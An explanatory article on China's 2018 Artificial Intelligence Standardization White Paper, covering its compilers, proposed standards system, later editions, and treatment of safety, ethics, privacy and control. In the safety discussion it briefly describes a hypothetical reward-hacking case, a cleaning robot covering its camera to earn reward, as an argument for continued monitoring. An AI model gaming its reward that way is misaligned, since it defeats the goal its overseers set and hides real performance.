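# China's 2018 Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper

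## What the white paper is and who wrote it

The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* is a 98-page document in which the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) proposed a national system of standards for artificial intelligence (AI). CESI, a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), compiled the paper with 29 companies, universities and other institutes. The Chinese original, *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）*, is dated January 2018. Most of the text is about technology, industry and the planning of standards, with a few pages on safety, ethics and privacy.

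The paper has no legal force. It matters because CESI was also central to organising China's AI standards work, which the government was setting up the month the paper came out.

### Standards and the law

A technical standard is a document that lets many people make, describe or measure something in the same way. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives a formal definition that also requires the parties to establish the document by consensus and a recognised body to approve it. For example, the white paper's tables include a 2014 Chinese standard for exchanging fingerprint images. If a scanner and a database both follow it, the database can read the scanner's images.

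China had just changed its law on the subject. According to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the legislature's standing committee passed the revision on 4 November 2017 and it took effect on 1 January 2018, so the white paper came out in the first month of the new rules. Until then the government had held most of the power to set standards, as SESEC's *Standards and legislation in China* explains, and the reform made some room for standards from the market. (SESEC is a project that posts a European standards expert to China.)

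The revised law, which SESEC translated as *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), recognises national, industry, local, social-organisation and enterprise standards. Only national standards can be mandatory. Mandatory standards cover matters such as human health, the safety of life and property, and national security, and nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails to meet them. All other national standards, and all industry and local standards, are "recommended", meaning the state encourages companies to adopt them but does not require it.

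Voluntary standards can still create legal duties. A company can ignore a recommended standard, but Article 27 requires it to disclose which standards it follows, and its products must then meet them. Under Article 36, the company is liable in civil law if they do not. Companies also face administrative pressure. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) describes China's policy-oriented domestic standards as closer to regulation, since companies can face audits against them even where the standards are not formally binding.

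The white paper is not a standard, and CESI has no power to issue national standards. The law gives that task to the State Council's standardization department, in practice the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), and a technical committee of interested parties drafts and reviews the standards. CESI listed the standards it thought urgent, but nobody was obliged to write or follow them. The paper's ethical principles are also not binding. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* describes them as considerations that CESI "recommended", and reserves the phrase "most official" for a set of principles that the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in 2019. Government agencies backed a plan for AI standards in 2020, when SAC, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and other central bodies together published their *Guidelines for the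 Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*.

### The plans behind it

The white paper followed two government plans from 2017. The State Council, China's cabinet, released *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. It set a target for China to lead in a range of AI fields by 2030, and its goals for 2020 included having initial technical standards for AI in place. Ding and colleagues counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan, compared with 26 of the word for "policy".

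MIIT's three-year action plan, dated 14 December 2017, was more concrete. SESEC's *Analysis on Policies and Standards on the Development of AI in China* (2021) lists eight product areas in which the ministry wanted breakthroughs by 2020, including connected cars, service robots, drones, medical image diagnosis and machine translation. One of the plan's four general goals was a support system for the AI industry, including a first version of a standards system, according to workwearchina's *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* (2019), a rough machine translation of a *21st Century Business Herald* report.

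CESI cites both plans on the first page of the white paper and recommends at the end that China carry out their provisions on standards. It also argues that China stood at roughly "the same starting line" as everyone else, because work on AI standards was only beginning worldwide and no country had a complete system. By moving quickly, CESI says, China could seize the "commanding heights" of the field, but it might lose the chance if it delayed.

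This claim is about AI standards, not AI in general. In its fourth chapter, the White Paper concedes that China needs to improve its capacity for AI innovation and that its standards work has a weak foundation. The White Paper was about right on the timing, since the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had set up their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, only in October 2017.

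Countries have a financial reason, among others, to set standards early. Ding and colleagues point out that a technical standard can include patented inventions, and that the patent owners collect royalties when other companies build equipment with them. They also describe a long-standing complaint that Chinese representatives were absent when others set the rules of the global internet. The white paper adds a domestic concern that different committees had separately written the existing standards in some fields that contribute to AI. The compilers thought that these scattered efforts could not support the whole field.

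### Guide, compiler and contributors

The cover names SAC's Second Industrial Department as the "guiding unit" (指导单位) and CESI as the "compiling unit" (编写单位). SAC is the national standards authority. CESI dates from 1963 and is a public institution directly under MIIT that develops standards and does testing, certification, training and industry research, according to UNIDO's *China Electronics Standardization institute(CESI)*. The notes to the English translation, CESI (2018), make the same distinction between guide and compiler.

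According to the preface, the Science and Technology Department of MIIT, which is not named on the cover, also guided the early work. CESI does not explain what this guidance involved. The guidance suggests official approval of the project and perhaps some control over the text, but it does not make the paper a SAC document, so Ding and colleagues are slightly imprecise when they write that SAC "issued" it.

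A list of 30 compiling organisations, including CESI, follows the cover, with a note that the order has no significance. Twenty-one are companies and nine are institutes or universities.

| Type | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Institutes (4) | CESI; the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology, both of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Shanghai Computer Software Technology Development Center |
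| Universities (5) | Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Peking University, Renmin University, Tsinghua University |
| Chinese companies (18) | Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Financial, Baidu, Beijing Shengzhiguang, Bytedance, China Telecom, Cloudwalk, DeepGlint, Haier's industrial intelligence institute, Huawei, iFlytek, iQiyi, Jixianyuan, Kaize, SenseTime, Shanghai Zhizhen, Tencent |
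| Subsidiaries of foreign companies (3) | IBM (China), Intel (China), Panasonic (China) |

The list includes many companies that stood to gain from the standards under discussion. SenseTime, Cloudwalk and DeepGlint, for example, all sold computer vision systems, a field in which the paper proposes several new standards. No independent civil society group is on the list. Ding and colleagues noted this at the time and contrasted it with the United States, where bodies such as the Partnership on AI and the AI Now Institute were leading similar discussions.

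The white paper names no individual authors on its cover or in its list of 30 organisations. Other sources identify at least one drafter, Guo Rui (郭锐), a legal scholar who taught corporate law and AI ethics at Renmin University. According to his Harvard biography, the Fairbank Center's *Rui Guo*, he contributed to the 2018 white paper and led the drafting of a report on the ethical risks of AI in 2019. A Future Forum biography also lists him as a drafter of the white paper. Neither biography specifies which chapter he worked on, though his field suggests the pages on safety, ethics and privacy. There is no record of who the other drafters were or how much each organisation wrote, so a company's name on the list is weak evidence that it agreed with any given sentence.

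### The General Group and the Expert Advisory Group

Section 4.6 of the white paper describes two new bodies that SAC approved in January 2018, a National AI Standardization General Group and an Expert Advisory Group. According to the white paper, several technical committees, including those for information technology, automation, information security and transport, handled parts of AI, but each kept to its own area and nobody was planning for AI as a whole. The General Group was meant to do this.

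CESI gives the General Group the job of drafting China's plans, policies and overall system for AI standards. The group also coordinates the technical content of national standards, decides which committee is responsible for each one, and is supposed to make sure that the general standards carry over into those for particular industries. It runs pilot projects and training, organises Chinese participation in international standards work, and can set up smaller groups on special topics. The Expert Advisory Group, which CESI describes only as well-known Chinese AI experts and scholars, advises the General Group on these tasks and comments on how standards are developed and applied.

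The white paper does not name the members of either group. The report that workwearchina reposted names a few of them, though the quality of the translation calls for some caution. It gives 18 January as the founding date and lists Zhao Bo as head of the General Group and Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as head of the advisers. The General Group's deputy heads included Wu Wenjun of Beihang University and others from organisations including Alibaba Cloud and Peking University. No full list of members has been found for either group.

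Zhao Bo was also the head of CESI. Huanqiu's *2018全国大数据标准化工作会议在京召开* (2018), a March news report, lists him in that post and Dai Hong as director of the SAC department that guided the white paper. CESI also hosts the General Group's secretariat. So when CESI proposed which standards China should write first, it was submitting its proposal to a coordinating group that its own head led and its own staff served. This gave the white paper more practical influence than its legal status would suggest.

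### Contents, definition and caveats

The paper has six chapters and two annexes. The first chapter explains the paper's motive and aims. The second covers the history of AI, a definition, and a general framework for describing AI systems. The third is the longest, at 26 pages, and covers the main technologies and the state of the industry, followed by about three pages on safety, ethics and privacy. The fourth reviews existing standards work in China and abroad, and the fifth sets out the proposed system of standards.

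The last chapter makes five recommendations in two pages: better overall planning, research on core technologies, work on the most urgent standards, public platforms for testing whether products conform to standards, and improved standards, laws and policies on safety, ethics and privacy. Its opening paragraph introduces priorities for China's *robot* standardization work (机器人标准化工作), wording that appears to be left over from another document.

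The first annex is a table of 200 existing, in-progress and planned standards. Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* lists the ten commercial applications in the second annex, including Alibaba's traffic management, Tencent's medical imaging and Kaize's system for identifying crowds for public security. At least nine come from companies that helped compile the white paper.

CESI reviews definitions of AI from a standard textbook, Wikipedia, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, then combines parts of them into its own. It defines AI as the theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use digital computers, or machines they control, to "simulate, extend and expand" human intelligence, perceive the environment, acquire knowledge, and use that knowledge to get the best result. The part about simulating and extending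 human intelligence is almost word for word from Baidu Baike, and the part about digital computers follows Britannica.

The white paper defines AI broadly enough to cover nearly any system that the industry might sell as AI. It then narrows the practical subject by dividing AI into weak and strong. Weak AI performs particular functions without real understanding or awareness, and the white paper puts every system that existed in 2018 in this class. Strong AI would really think and be conscious of itself. The white paper reports American experts' view that strong AI was at least several decades away. It also discusses trying to reach strong AI by copying the structure of the brain, and says engineers might be able to make such a copy within decades.

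In the preface, CESI says that the paper is not a full survey of AI and that it tries to keep statements of opinion to a minimum. CESI calls the paper only an "initial link" between AI technology, the industry and standardization, and promises further revisions as all three develop. A later edition, CESI (2021), came out in July 2021. Its guiding units were the General Group and a new AI subcommittee of the national committee on information technology standards.

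## The proposed system of AI standards

A standards system (标准体系) is a planned, ordered set of standards for a whole field, including those not yet written. China already had guidelines for such systems in robotics, smart manufacturing and connected cars, and CESI refers to all three in its proposal for AI. The proposed system contains 200 standards in six parts, and 31 of them are marked as urgently needed.

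### The problems behind the proposal

Fingerprint recognition shows how the work of China's separate technical committees could overlap. According to CESI, the national committee on information technology was drafting general requirements for fingerprint readers, while the committee on information security was drafting technical requirements for fingerprint recognition systems. One document can cover the device and the other its protection against attack, so the two need not conflict, but a manufacturer has to read both. CESI wanted clearer boundaries between the committees.

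CESI also observes that users and developers generally treat an AI system as a "black box". To address this, it proposes a technical framework that names a system's components and defines what each one does. This would provide modest transparency, since a buyer could learn that a product has one component for recognising speech and another for choosing a reply, but not why it gave a particular reply.

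CESI also complains about lock-in. It writes that large companies were building closed ecosystems around their own deep-learning frameworks (the software engineers use to build and train neural networks), and that users found it hard to move their data elsewhere. CESI proposes a standard way to represent and compress neural networks, so that a model trained in one framework could run in another. This would more clearly help users move their models than their data, because a common file format for networks does not help a customer retrieve old recordings or records. Industry already had such a format. Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and others had released the Open Neural Network Exchange in 2017, according to CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), and Huawei was among the hardware makers that later supported it.

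The remaining needs range from agreed definitions to product testing. CESI says the quality of face recognition systems, smart speakers and service robots is uneven. It wants a scale for rating how intelligent a system is, though it concedes that any such scale is contentious. It also argues that AI systems that directly affect human safety should meet standards and be assessed before they are widely used. It admits that standards on ethics and 安全 (which covers both safety and security) often lag behind the technology.

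### The reference architecture

Section 2.3 of the white paper presents a general reference framework (参考框架) for AI systems. Its horizontal axis is an "intelligent information chain" with five steps: sensing, representation, reasoning, decision, and execution or output. For example, when someone asks a smart speaker about tomorrow's weather, the microphone picks up the question. Software then turns the sound into a form that a computer can process, searches for matching information, ranks the possible answers and speaks the best one. CESI describes the process as refining data into information, then knowledge, then wisdom.

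The vertical axis, the "IT value chain", runs from the underlying hardware up to finished products and industries. Four roles share the work:

- Infrastructure providers supply chips, sensors, networks and computing platforms.
- Information providers supply the data, such as speech, images or readings from connected devices.
- Information processors, usually algorithm engineers and technology companies, carry out the steps from representation to output.
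- The system coordinator sets the overall requirements, including legal and policy ones, and monitors and audits whether the system meets them.

A block labelled "security, privacy, ethics" covers all four roles, and a management function covers everything, including that block. CESI says the block should use technical measures to protect participants' security and privacy, but assigns it no task related to ethics. The coordinator is responsible for auditing, so it would presumably also check compliance with any ethical rules, though CESI does not say so.

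CESI presents the architecture as suitable for AI in general. In the white paper's fourth chapter, however, it doubts that anyone can write a general framework for such a varied field, and suggests that a framework for machine learning would be more realistic. The international subcommittee SC 42 had taken this narrower approach in one of its first two projects, a framework for AI systems that use machine learning.

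### The six parts

The standards system has a similar shape, with foundations at the bottom, industries at the top and a strip for security and ethics down the side. The table shows what each part covers and some entries from CESI's list that would be relevant to a smart speaker. CESI does not work through an example like this, so the matches are based on the entries' titles.

| Part | What it covers | Standards relevant to a smart speaker |
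|---|---|---|
| A. Foundations | Terminology, reference architecture, data, testing | Vocabulary for speech recognition and synthesis (2006) |
| B. Platforms and support | Big data, cloud computing, sensors, chips, edge computing (processing on or near the device), AI platforms | Guide to assessing chip performance (planned) |
| C. Key technologies | Machine learning, language processing, computer vision, human-computer interaction, biometrics, virtual and augmented reality | Specification for Chinese speech recognition (2007); guide to evaluating smart speakers (planned) |
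| D. Products and services | Robots, vehicles, terminals, services | None for speakers in particular |
| E. Applications | Twelve fields, including homes, hospitals, factories and courts | Home network series (2013–2014); smart-home communication protocol (planned) |
| F. Security/ethics | Safety, security, ethics, privacy | Security of connected sensing devices and of their data transmission (both in preparation) |

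The parts are meant to build on each other. Part A supports the rest, because two laboratories cannot compare results unless they use the same terms and kind of test. Part B joins hardware, software, networks and data into platforms that can run the technologies of Part C. Part D covers what companies make from those technologies, and Part E adapts the standards below it to particular industries. Part F applies to all the others, so a smart speaker's chip, speech software and connection to the home network would each have their own security requirements.

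The classification is also somewhat untidy. CESI lists the evaluation guide for smart speakers under Part C, with speech technology, although a speaker is a product. The smart terminal entries in Part D cover phones, televisions, handheld forestry devices and terminals for electrical substations, but not speakers. A speaker manufacturer who looked only in the products section would miss the guide.

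### The list of 200 standards

A count of the entries in the white paper's first annex, its Table 4, gives these figures for each part:

| Part | Published | In preparation | Planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Foundations | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B. Platforms and support | 8 | 19 | 6 | 33 |
| C. Key technologies | 23 | 27 | 17 | 67 |
| D. Products and services | 18 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| E. Applications | 24 | 28 | 3 | 55 |
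| F. Security/ethics | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 81 | 88 | 31 | 200 |

These totals follow CESI's labels, at least one of which looks wrong. CESI marks a conceptual model for smart televisions as in preparation, but the entry already has a standard number from 2016. Correcting that label would make the totals 82 published and 87 in preparation.

Most of the 200 standards are not specifically about AI. Only 12 have titles containing the Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能). Four of these are vocabularies published between 2001 and 2006, and the other eight did not exist yet. The rest of the list covers subjects on which AI products may depend, such as cloud storage, home networks, smart cities and medical sensors. For some entries, even that connection is weak. The section on smart vehicles includes a 1996 specification for the radio systems of unmanned reconnaissance aircraft,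 and a safety standard for industrial trucks whose title excludes driverless trucks.

That truck standard and one on the safety of industrial robot systems are the only published national standards in the list with the mandatory code GB. The rest have the code GB/T, which means they are recommended. The binding national rules in CESI's AI system at the time therefore dealt with the physical safety of industrial machinery.

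CESI marks 20 entries as adoptions of international standards, nine of them identical to the original and 11 modified. Nineteen are in biometrics and the other is the robot safety standard. The real number is probably higher, since five more entries, including the four AI vocabularies, have the same titles as international standards listed in the white paper's fourth chapter. The international committee on biometrics had already published 121 standards, so China started behind other countries in biometrics and was building on their work.

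The 31 planned standards in Table 4 are the same ones that Table 3 lists as urgently needed. Three are foundational and would cover AI terminology, a reference architecture, and a guide to grading and assessing AI systems. Seventeen are for key technologies, and eight of those are for speech, where China already had five published standards to build on. The emphasis on speech also suited some of the compilers. One of the eight would cover the automatic assessment of speech, and the white paper's second annex features iFlytek's system for scoring spoken English examinations. iFlytek, as a contributor, could therefore benefit from the list, though the overlap does not prove that it asked for the standard.

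### Security and ethics in the list

In section 5.2.6, which covers Part F, CESI admits that there were still few standards on the security of AI itself, as opposed to the security of biometrics, self-driving cars or big data. It therefore calls for research on a reference architecture for AI security, security risks, ethical design and security assessment, and for requirements and tests for algorithms, products and systems. It also wants work on particular industries. In finance, for example, it suggests standards on the misuse of data held in back-office systems.

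Little of this appears on the list. Of the ten entries under Part F, six concern the security of the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices), two concern cloud services, and one concerns biometric authentication. The only entry specific to AI is a planned standard on "security situational awareness" (安全态势感知), which means monitoring threats across a system or network. CESI gives only the title, so it is unclear whether the standard would protect AI systems or use AI to protect something else.

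None of the 200 titles mentions ethics or privacy, and Table 3 changes the category's name from "security/ethics" to "security". CESI knew that other organisations were writing ethical standards, because the white paper's fourth chapter lists seven projects at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), including standards on the transparency of autonomous systems and on algorithmic bias.

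In CESI's defence, standards on safety appear elsewhere in the list, such as those for educational robots and a planned safety test for virtual reality headsets. Section 5.2.6 describes a direction for research, and a committee can hardly draft a standard on ethical design before it knows what to require. But CESI chose the 31 urgent standards itself. They include five parts of a series on evaluating speech systems and a data format for augmented reality face effects, but nothing on bias, privacy or the assessment of dangerous systems.

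### From six parts to eight

In the 2020 national guidelines, the Standardization Administration of China and the other agencies kept the outline of CESI's design but expanded it to eight parts. They split platforms into supporting technology, such as cloud computing and sensors, and basic software and hardware, such as chips and development frameworks. They also separated general techniques like machine learning from more specific ones like speech and computer vision. Brain-inspired and quantum computing were new, as were several of the 16 application fields, including education, energy, public security and gaming.

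The agencies wanted to settle the overall design and finish preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. By 2023, they wanted an initial system in place, along with a platform for testing and verifying AI standards.

Security and ethics gained the most detail in the 2020 guidelines. These divide security and privacy protection into six areas, from data and algorithms to supply chains and finished products, and list smart speakers and smart door locks among the products that could have their own security standards. Ethics has a separate heading, with healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main areas for research, but the passage is only a few lines long and sets out no specific requirements. CESI wrote in 2018 that the security and ethics part of the system would provide security standards and support the development of AI, while in 2020 the agencies wanted it to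 "establish a compliance system for AI".

In March 2020 the national committee on information technology gained an AI subcommittee, the Chinese counterpart of SC 42, whose remit includes risk management, trustworthiness and governance. This gave AI standards a permanent committee, which they had lacked in 2018. The older committees kept their own areas. In 2021 the China Electronics Standardization Institute acknowledged that the AI standards system still overlapped with those for robots, cloud computing and smart cities, and said it dealt with this by referring to their existing guidelines. Separate standards for fingerprint devices and for the security of fingerprint systems had come out by then.

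### What happened to the planned standards

In the white paper's 2021 edition, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) counts 215 AI standards that Chinese organisations had issued, approved, studied or planned. The annex has 215 rows, but five standards appear twice, so it lists 210 different standards. It marks 162 rows as issued, double the 81 published standards in the 2018 edition. The increase does not come only from three years of new work, because the 2021 list includes older standards that CESI had previously left out, such as a 2012 series on testing biometric systems.

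The standards for intelligent speech interaction systems came out in the reverse of the order that CESI's diagram implies, with specific applications before general rules. Parts 2 to 5 of the series, which cover home appliances, customer service, mobile devices and cars, were published in 2018. Part 1, the general specification, was one of the 31 urgent standards and was published in 2020 as GB/T 36464.1.

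Work on AI terminology was slower. CESI had put it at the top of the urgent list, and the State Council had wanted initial AI standards by 2020, but the project was still under study in July 2021. SC 42's international terminology standard was also still under study then, though it had passed its initial vote before the 2018 white paper came out. SC 42 had issued only eight documents by that time, five of them on big data.

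The standard for representing neural networks, the China Electronics Standardization Institute's (CESI) response to lock-in, was also under study. Its first part had narrowed to convolutional networks, a type often used for images. In the same edition, CESI recommended that China cultivate "de facto standards", which become standards through wide adoption, and called them the "assassin's mace" of industrial competition. This recommendation is in tension with the 2018 complaint about lock-in, since companies that succeed this way can also lock in their users.

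Industry associations took up some subjects before the national standards system did. CESI had listed an urgent need for technical requirements for systems that help doctors read medical images. An association standard came out in 2020, while a national one was still only planned in 2021.

The smart speaker guide, the AI reference architecture and the standard on security situational awareness do not appear in the 2021 list under those names. They may have been renamed or merged into other projects rather than abandoned. There is some further evidence that plans for the reference architecture changed, since the 2021 list has no entries in that category and the new edition presents a life-cycle model and an ecosystem framework that it describes as internationally recognised.

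Part F, now Part H, grew from 10 rows to 33. Most of the additions were again general information security standards, for phones, industrial control systems and radio tags. Only two were specific to AI. One was a planned standard on machine learning that protects privacy. The other, the sole entry under ethics, was a model for assessing the risks of AI products, an association standard that was still under study. It covers bias, transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, among other things, and developers and outside assessors would use it to rate a product's level of risk.

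## What it says on safety, ethics, privacy and control

CESI discusses safety, ethics and privacy in section 3.3 of the white paper, although none of the 200 standards on its list is about ethics or privacy. It starts by arguing that AI can develop only if the public trusts that its benefits far outweigh its harms, and that AI must therefore follow ethical principles that society accepts. It gives privacy special attention because AI involves recording and analysing more and more personal data.

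### The safety argument

In section 3.3.1 the word 安全 mostly means safety, since the main worry is harm that nobody intended. CESI argues in five steps:

1. Once someone starts an AI system, it makes decisions without further instructions, and some of these may have results that nobody expected.
2. The designers and manufacturers may not be able to predict a product's risks.
3. Dangerous AI is cheap to make. Nuclear technology needs large facilities, but a person with the right skills can make AI products anywhere, without costly infrastructure.
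4. Outsiders cannot trace how AI programs run, and it is hard to control how far and how fast they spread.
5. Traditional methods of control are therefore unavailable, so regulators have to consider "deeper" ethical issues and make sure that AI and its uses meet ethical requirements.

CESI reasons that a system's initial settings affect how it achieves its goals, so developers must make those goals "consistent with the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans", as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) puts it. The system should then make relatively safe decisions even when its environment changes. This is close to what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to.

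CESI also wants the law to set out specific rights and duties for developers, manufacturers, service providers and users. The people involved in one AI technology may live in countries with no common agreement on AI, so CESI recommends that China promote worldwide principles and standards.

### Problems with the argument

The fifth step does not follow from the others. Someone who can build dangerous AI cheaply and in secret can also ignore an ethical requirement. CESI may mean that developers should build good behaviour into their systems because nobody can supervise every decision. This argument is reasonable for developers who cooperate, but it does not help with the people described in the third step. The legal duties CESI proposes are also a traditional method of control, and they work only if the authorities can find out who made or used a system.

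It is also unclear who decides what "most humans" want. CESI says ethical requirements should rest on careful thought and broad public consensus, but does not explain how to find that consensus or what to do when countries disagree. A majority might also want something that harms a minority. CESI mentions respect for human rights in its first ethical principle, which could protect the minority, but does not say whether rights come before the majority's interests.

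Developers also cannot settle everything at the start. In section 2.2, CESI writes that AI systems should ideally learn and update their models as their environment, data or tasks change. This means a system's behaviour may change after release. The white paper also describes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by experience which actions earn the most reward. The designers choose the reward, but the system works out how to get it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing little dirt might learn to cover its camera. Developers would therefore need to keep testing and monitoring a system as well as choosing good goals for it.

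The claim about infrastructure was already doubtful in 2018. CESI says in its chapter on the industry that training deep neural networks takes a huge amount of computation, mostly on clusters of specialised chips. The claim is plainly wrong for the most capable models of 2025 and 2026, whose training requires very large, expensive data centres. These are much easier for governments to find and inspect than a programmer with a laptop.

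But CESI's concern about how AI spreads has held up better than its claim about how cheaply people can make it. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), other people can copy and adapt the model for far less than it cost to train, and the company cannot take it back.

### The two ethical principles

Section 3.3.2 has two main principles, and the second contains two narrower ones:

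- The principle of human interests (人类利益原则): the ultimate goal of AI should be to serve human interests.
- The principle of liability (责任原则): there should be clear systems of responsibility for both developing and applying AI.
  - Transparency (透明度原则) applies to development.
  - Consistency of rights and responsibilities (权责一致原则) applies to the use of AI in products and services.

CESI's first principle includes respecting human rights, benefiting people and the natural environment as much as possible, and reducing technical risks and social harm. CESI wants governments to educate people about AI ethics and safety, and society to watch for misuse.

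It also warns about biased decisions, using the example of a university that assesses applications with machine learning. If the university trained the system on past admissions that discriminated by gender, the system might learn to do the same. CESI says repeated calculations could make the bias progressively worse. It does not explain how, but this could happen if the university added each year's biased decisions to the next year's training data. The example also shows a weakness in the safety argument, since the university could give the system an acceptable goal, such as finding the best students, and still get unfair results.

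The principle of liability is meant to let the authorities hold developers to account and people who are harmed seek compensation. Transparency supports this because, according to CESI, it is hard to assign responsibility for a decision without knowing how and why the system made it. CESI also wants developers to be open about where their data comes from, since even a data set with no apparent problems may contain hidden bias. It says they should also watch for harm from several AI systems working together, but gives no example.

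The rule on consistency of rights and responsibilities is meant to balance oversight with commercial secrecy. Companies should keep records of necessary business data and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their commercial applications. In return, they may use intellectual property rights or trade secrets to protect their "core parameters".

These demands can conflict. Suppose a rejected applicant wants to know why the university's system gave her a low score. To answer her, the university may need information about the model that the company that built it considers a trade secret. One solution would be to let a regulator inspect the model in confidence, but CESI does not propose this. It also leaves words such as "necessary" and "reasonable" undefined. It does admit that the AI industry had not yet balanced trade secrets with transparency, and that engineers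 often overlooked ethics.

Elsewhere in the white paper, CESI says that deep learning gives up interpretability to learn more effectively. Even a company that published all its parameters might therefore be unable to explain a particular decision.

### Privacy and consent

The privacy section is the most specific of the three. According to CESI, existing rules covered the collection of personal information with and without a person's explicit consent. AI makes this approach inadequate because it can infer things that people never agreed to disclose. It can work out private facts from public data, or use one person's information to learn about the online behaviour and relationships of friends, relatives and colleagues, who may never have consented.

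CESI also says AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use citizens' data. It says this could improve public services, but that departments and individual officials might misuse the data. It asks for "sufficient attention" to this risk but proposes no independent regulator, court order or other specific check on the government.

In its general proposals, CESI wants the law to regulate the collection and use of data directly, even where people have consented, and to regulate inferences that reveal more than they agreed to disclose. It also wants practical standard procedures that help developers protect privacy.

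The last proposal is for "algorithmic agents" that manage consent on a person's behalf. For example, an agent might share someone's location with a taxi company during a journey but refuse to share it with an advertiser. The white paper's fourth chapter lists a similar IEEE project, a standard for personal data AI agents, although CESI does not connect the two. Such an agent could save people from reading consent forms, but it could not stop a company from inferring facts about them from their friends' data, which is one of the problems CESI set out to solve.

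### Face recognition in the annex

The seventh case study in the white paper's second annex describes a police face recognition system that does much of what the privacy section warns about. Chongqing Kaize, which helped compile the white paper, supplied this account of its own system. Cameras at the entrances and exits of public places record the faces of people who pass, and software compares them with police databases and watchlists. The system is meant to keep an image, facial features and a record of movements for each person who passes.

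At a shopping centre in Chongqing, the police put local fugitives, drug users and people with a record of theft on the watchlist. CESI reproduces Kaize's statement that the system helped them catch several of the drug users and people with theft records, but Kaize does not say that these people had committed a new offence. The police also used the system to investigate two burglaries in December 2014, by comparing the faces that cameras had captured near both scenes. The software ranked the matches by similarity, and officers picked out two suspects. The police also used it to trace the movements of a missing person with a mental illness.

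These are plausible uses for the police, and finding a missing person may well be in that person's interest. But the case study doesn't discuss privacy. Kaize mentions different levels of access for police units, but not how often the system identifies the wrong person, how long the police keep the images or how someone could challenge a match. CESI's privacy section calls for rules on collecting data as well as using it, and at the shopping centre the police scanned everyone, not only suspects. CESI might argue that catching burglars is not the improper use of data it warned about, but that would not address the collection.

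### "Secure and controllable" AI

The phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控) sounds like a principle for keeping AI under human control, but it is not one of the white paper's ethical principles. It appears in the sixth chapter, where CESI recommends more research on core technologies and gives "secure and controllable" AI as the direction for that research. CESI does not define the phrase, which could mean at least three things:

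- People can predict, supervise and stop what an AI system does.
- The system and its data are protected against attack and misuse.
- China controls the technology it depends on, so that foreign suppliers cannot cut it off or build in weaknesses.

The context best supports the third meaning. The recommendation is about overcoming bottlenecks in basic theory and core technology, and CESI says elsewhere that China was well behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips. In another case study, Baidu describes machine translation with fully Chinese-owned intellectual property as important for the country's information security. The other meanings remain possible because the phrase describes AI itself, not only its supply. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that CESI was worried about losing control of AI.

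CESI addresses human control in section 2.2, where it says that AI should serve people and should not harm them, especially on purpose. But the safety section does not discuss systems that might resist being switched off or pursue power, and it does not treat strong AI separately.

This fits CESI's view of the technology. CESI reports American experts' opinion that strong AI was at least decades away, and describes a mainstream view that more data and computing power would not be enough to create it. On this view, people would first have to understand how intelligence works, which most brain scientists expected to take centuries or longer, if it was possible at all. By contrast, in "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. The comparison is inexact because CESI's strong AI would be conscious,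 while the AI in the scenario would not need to be.

### Later Chinese texts

The white paper's clearest successor is its 2021 edition, in which the China Electronics Standardization Institute says it is building on the 2018 text. But the 2021 table of contents no longer has a section on safety, ethics and privacy.

Some of that discussion may have continued in the General Group's *AI Ethical Risks Analysis Report*, which MERICS (2021) lists in a timeline of Chinese work on AI ethics. The white paper and the report are linked through CESI, which runs the group's secretariat, and Guo Rui, who worked on both.

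A separate series deals with AI security. The first *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*, from CESI (2019), focuses on the security of AI itself, a subject on which the 2018 white paper had found few standards. Its preface cites the 2017 national AI plan and Xi Jinping's call to keep AI secure, reliable and controllable, but not the 2018 white paper. There is an institutional connection, since SESEC (2020) names CESI, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba among the 29 compilers, and all five had also worked on the 2018 text. The next edition, TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), explicitly builds on the 2019 one. (TC260 is the national committee on information security standards.)

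In June 2019, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (2019) adopted "secure and controllable" as an ethical principle, the fifth of its eight governance principles. Under this principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and people should be able to audit, supervise and trace them. This is much closer to human control than the wording in CESI's research recommendation. Other principles cover privacy, including a way to withdraw consent, and the responsibilities of developers and users. These resemble CESI's ideas, but they were common in AI ethics by then, so the similarity does not show that the committee took them from the white paper.

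The committee also called for continued research on the risks of more advanced AI. A few weeks earlier, BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) had encouraged research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The organisations that endorsed the Beijing principles included Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all of which had helped compile CESI's white paper. In July 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on ethics in an "era of superintelligence". Fan Kefeng, a CESI expert, was one of the report's advisers.

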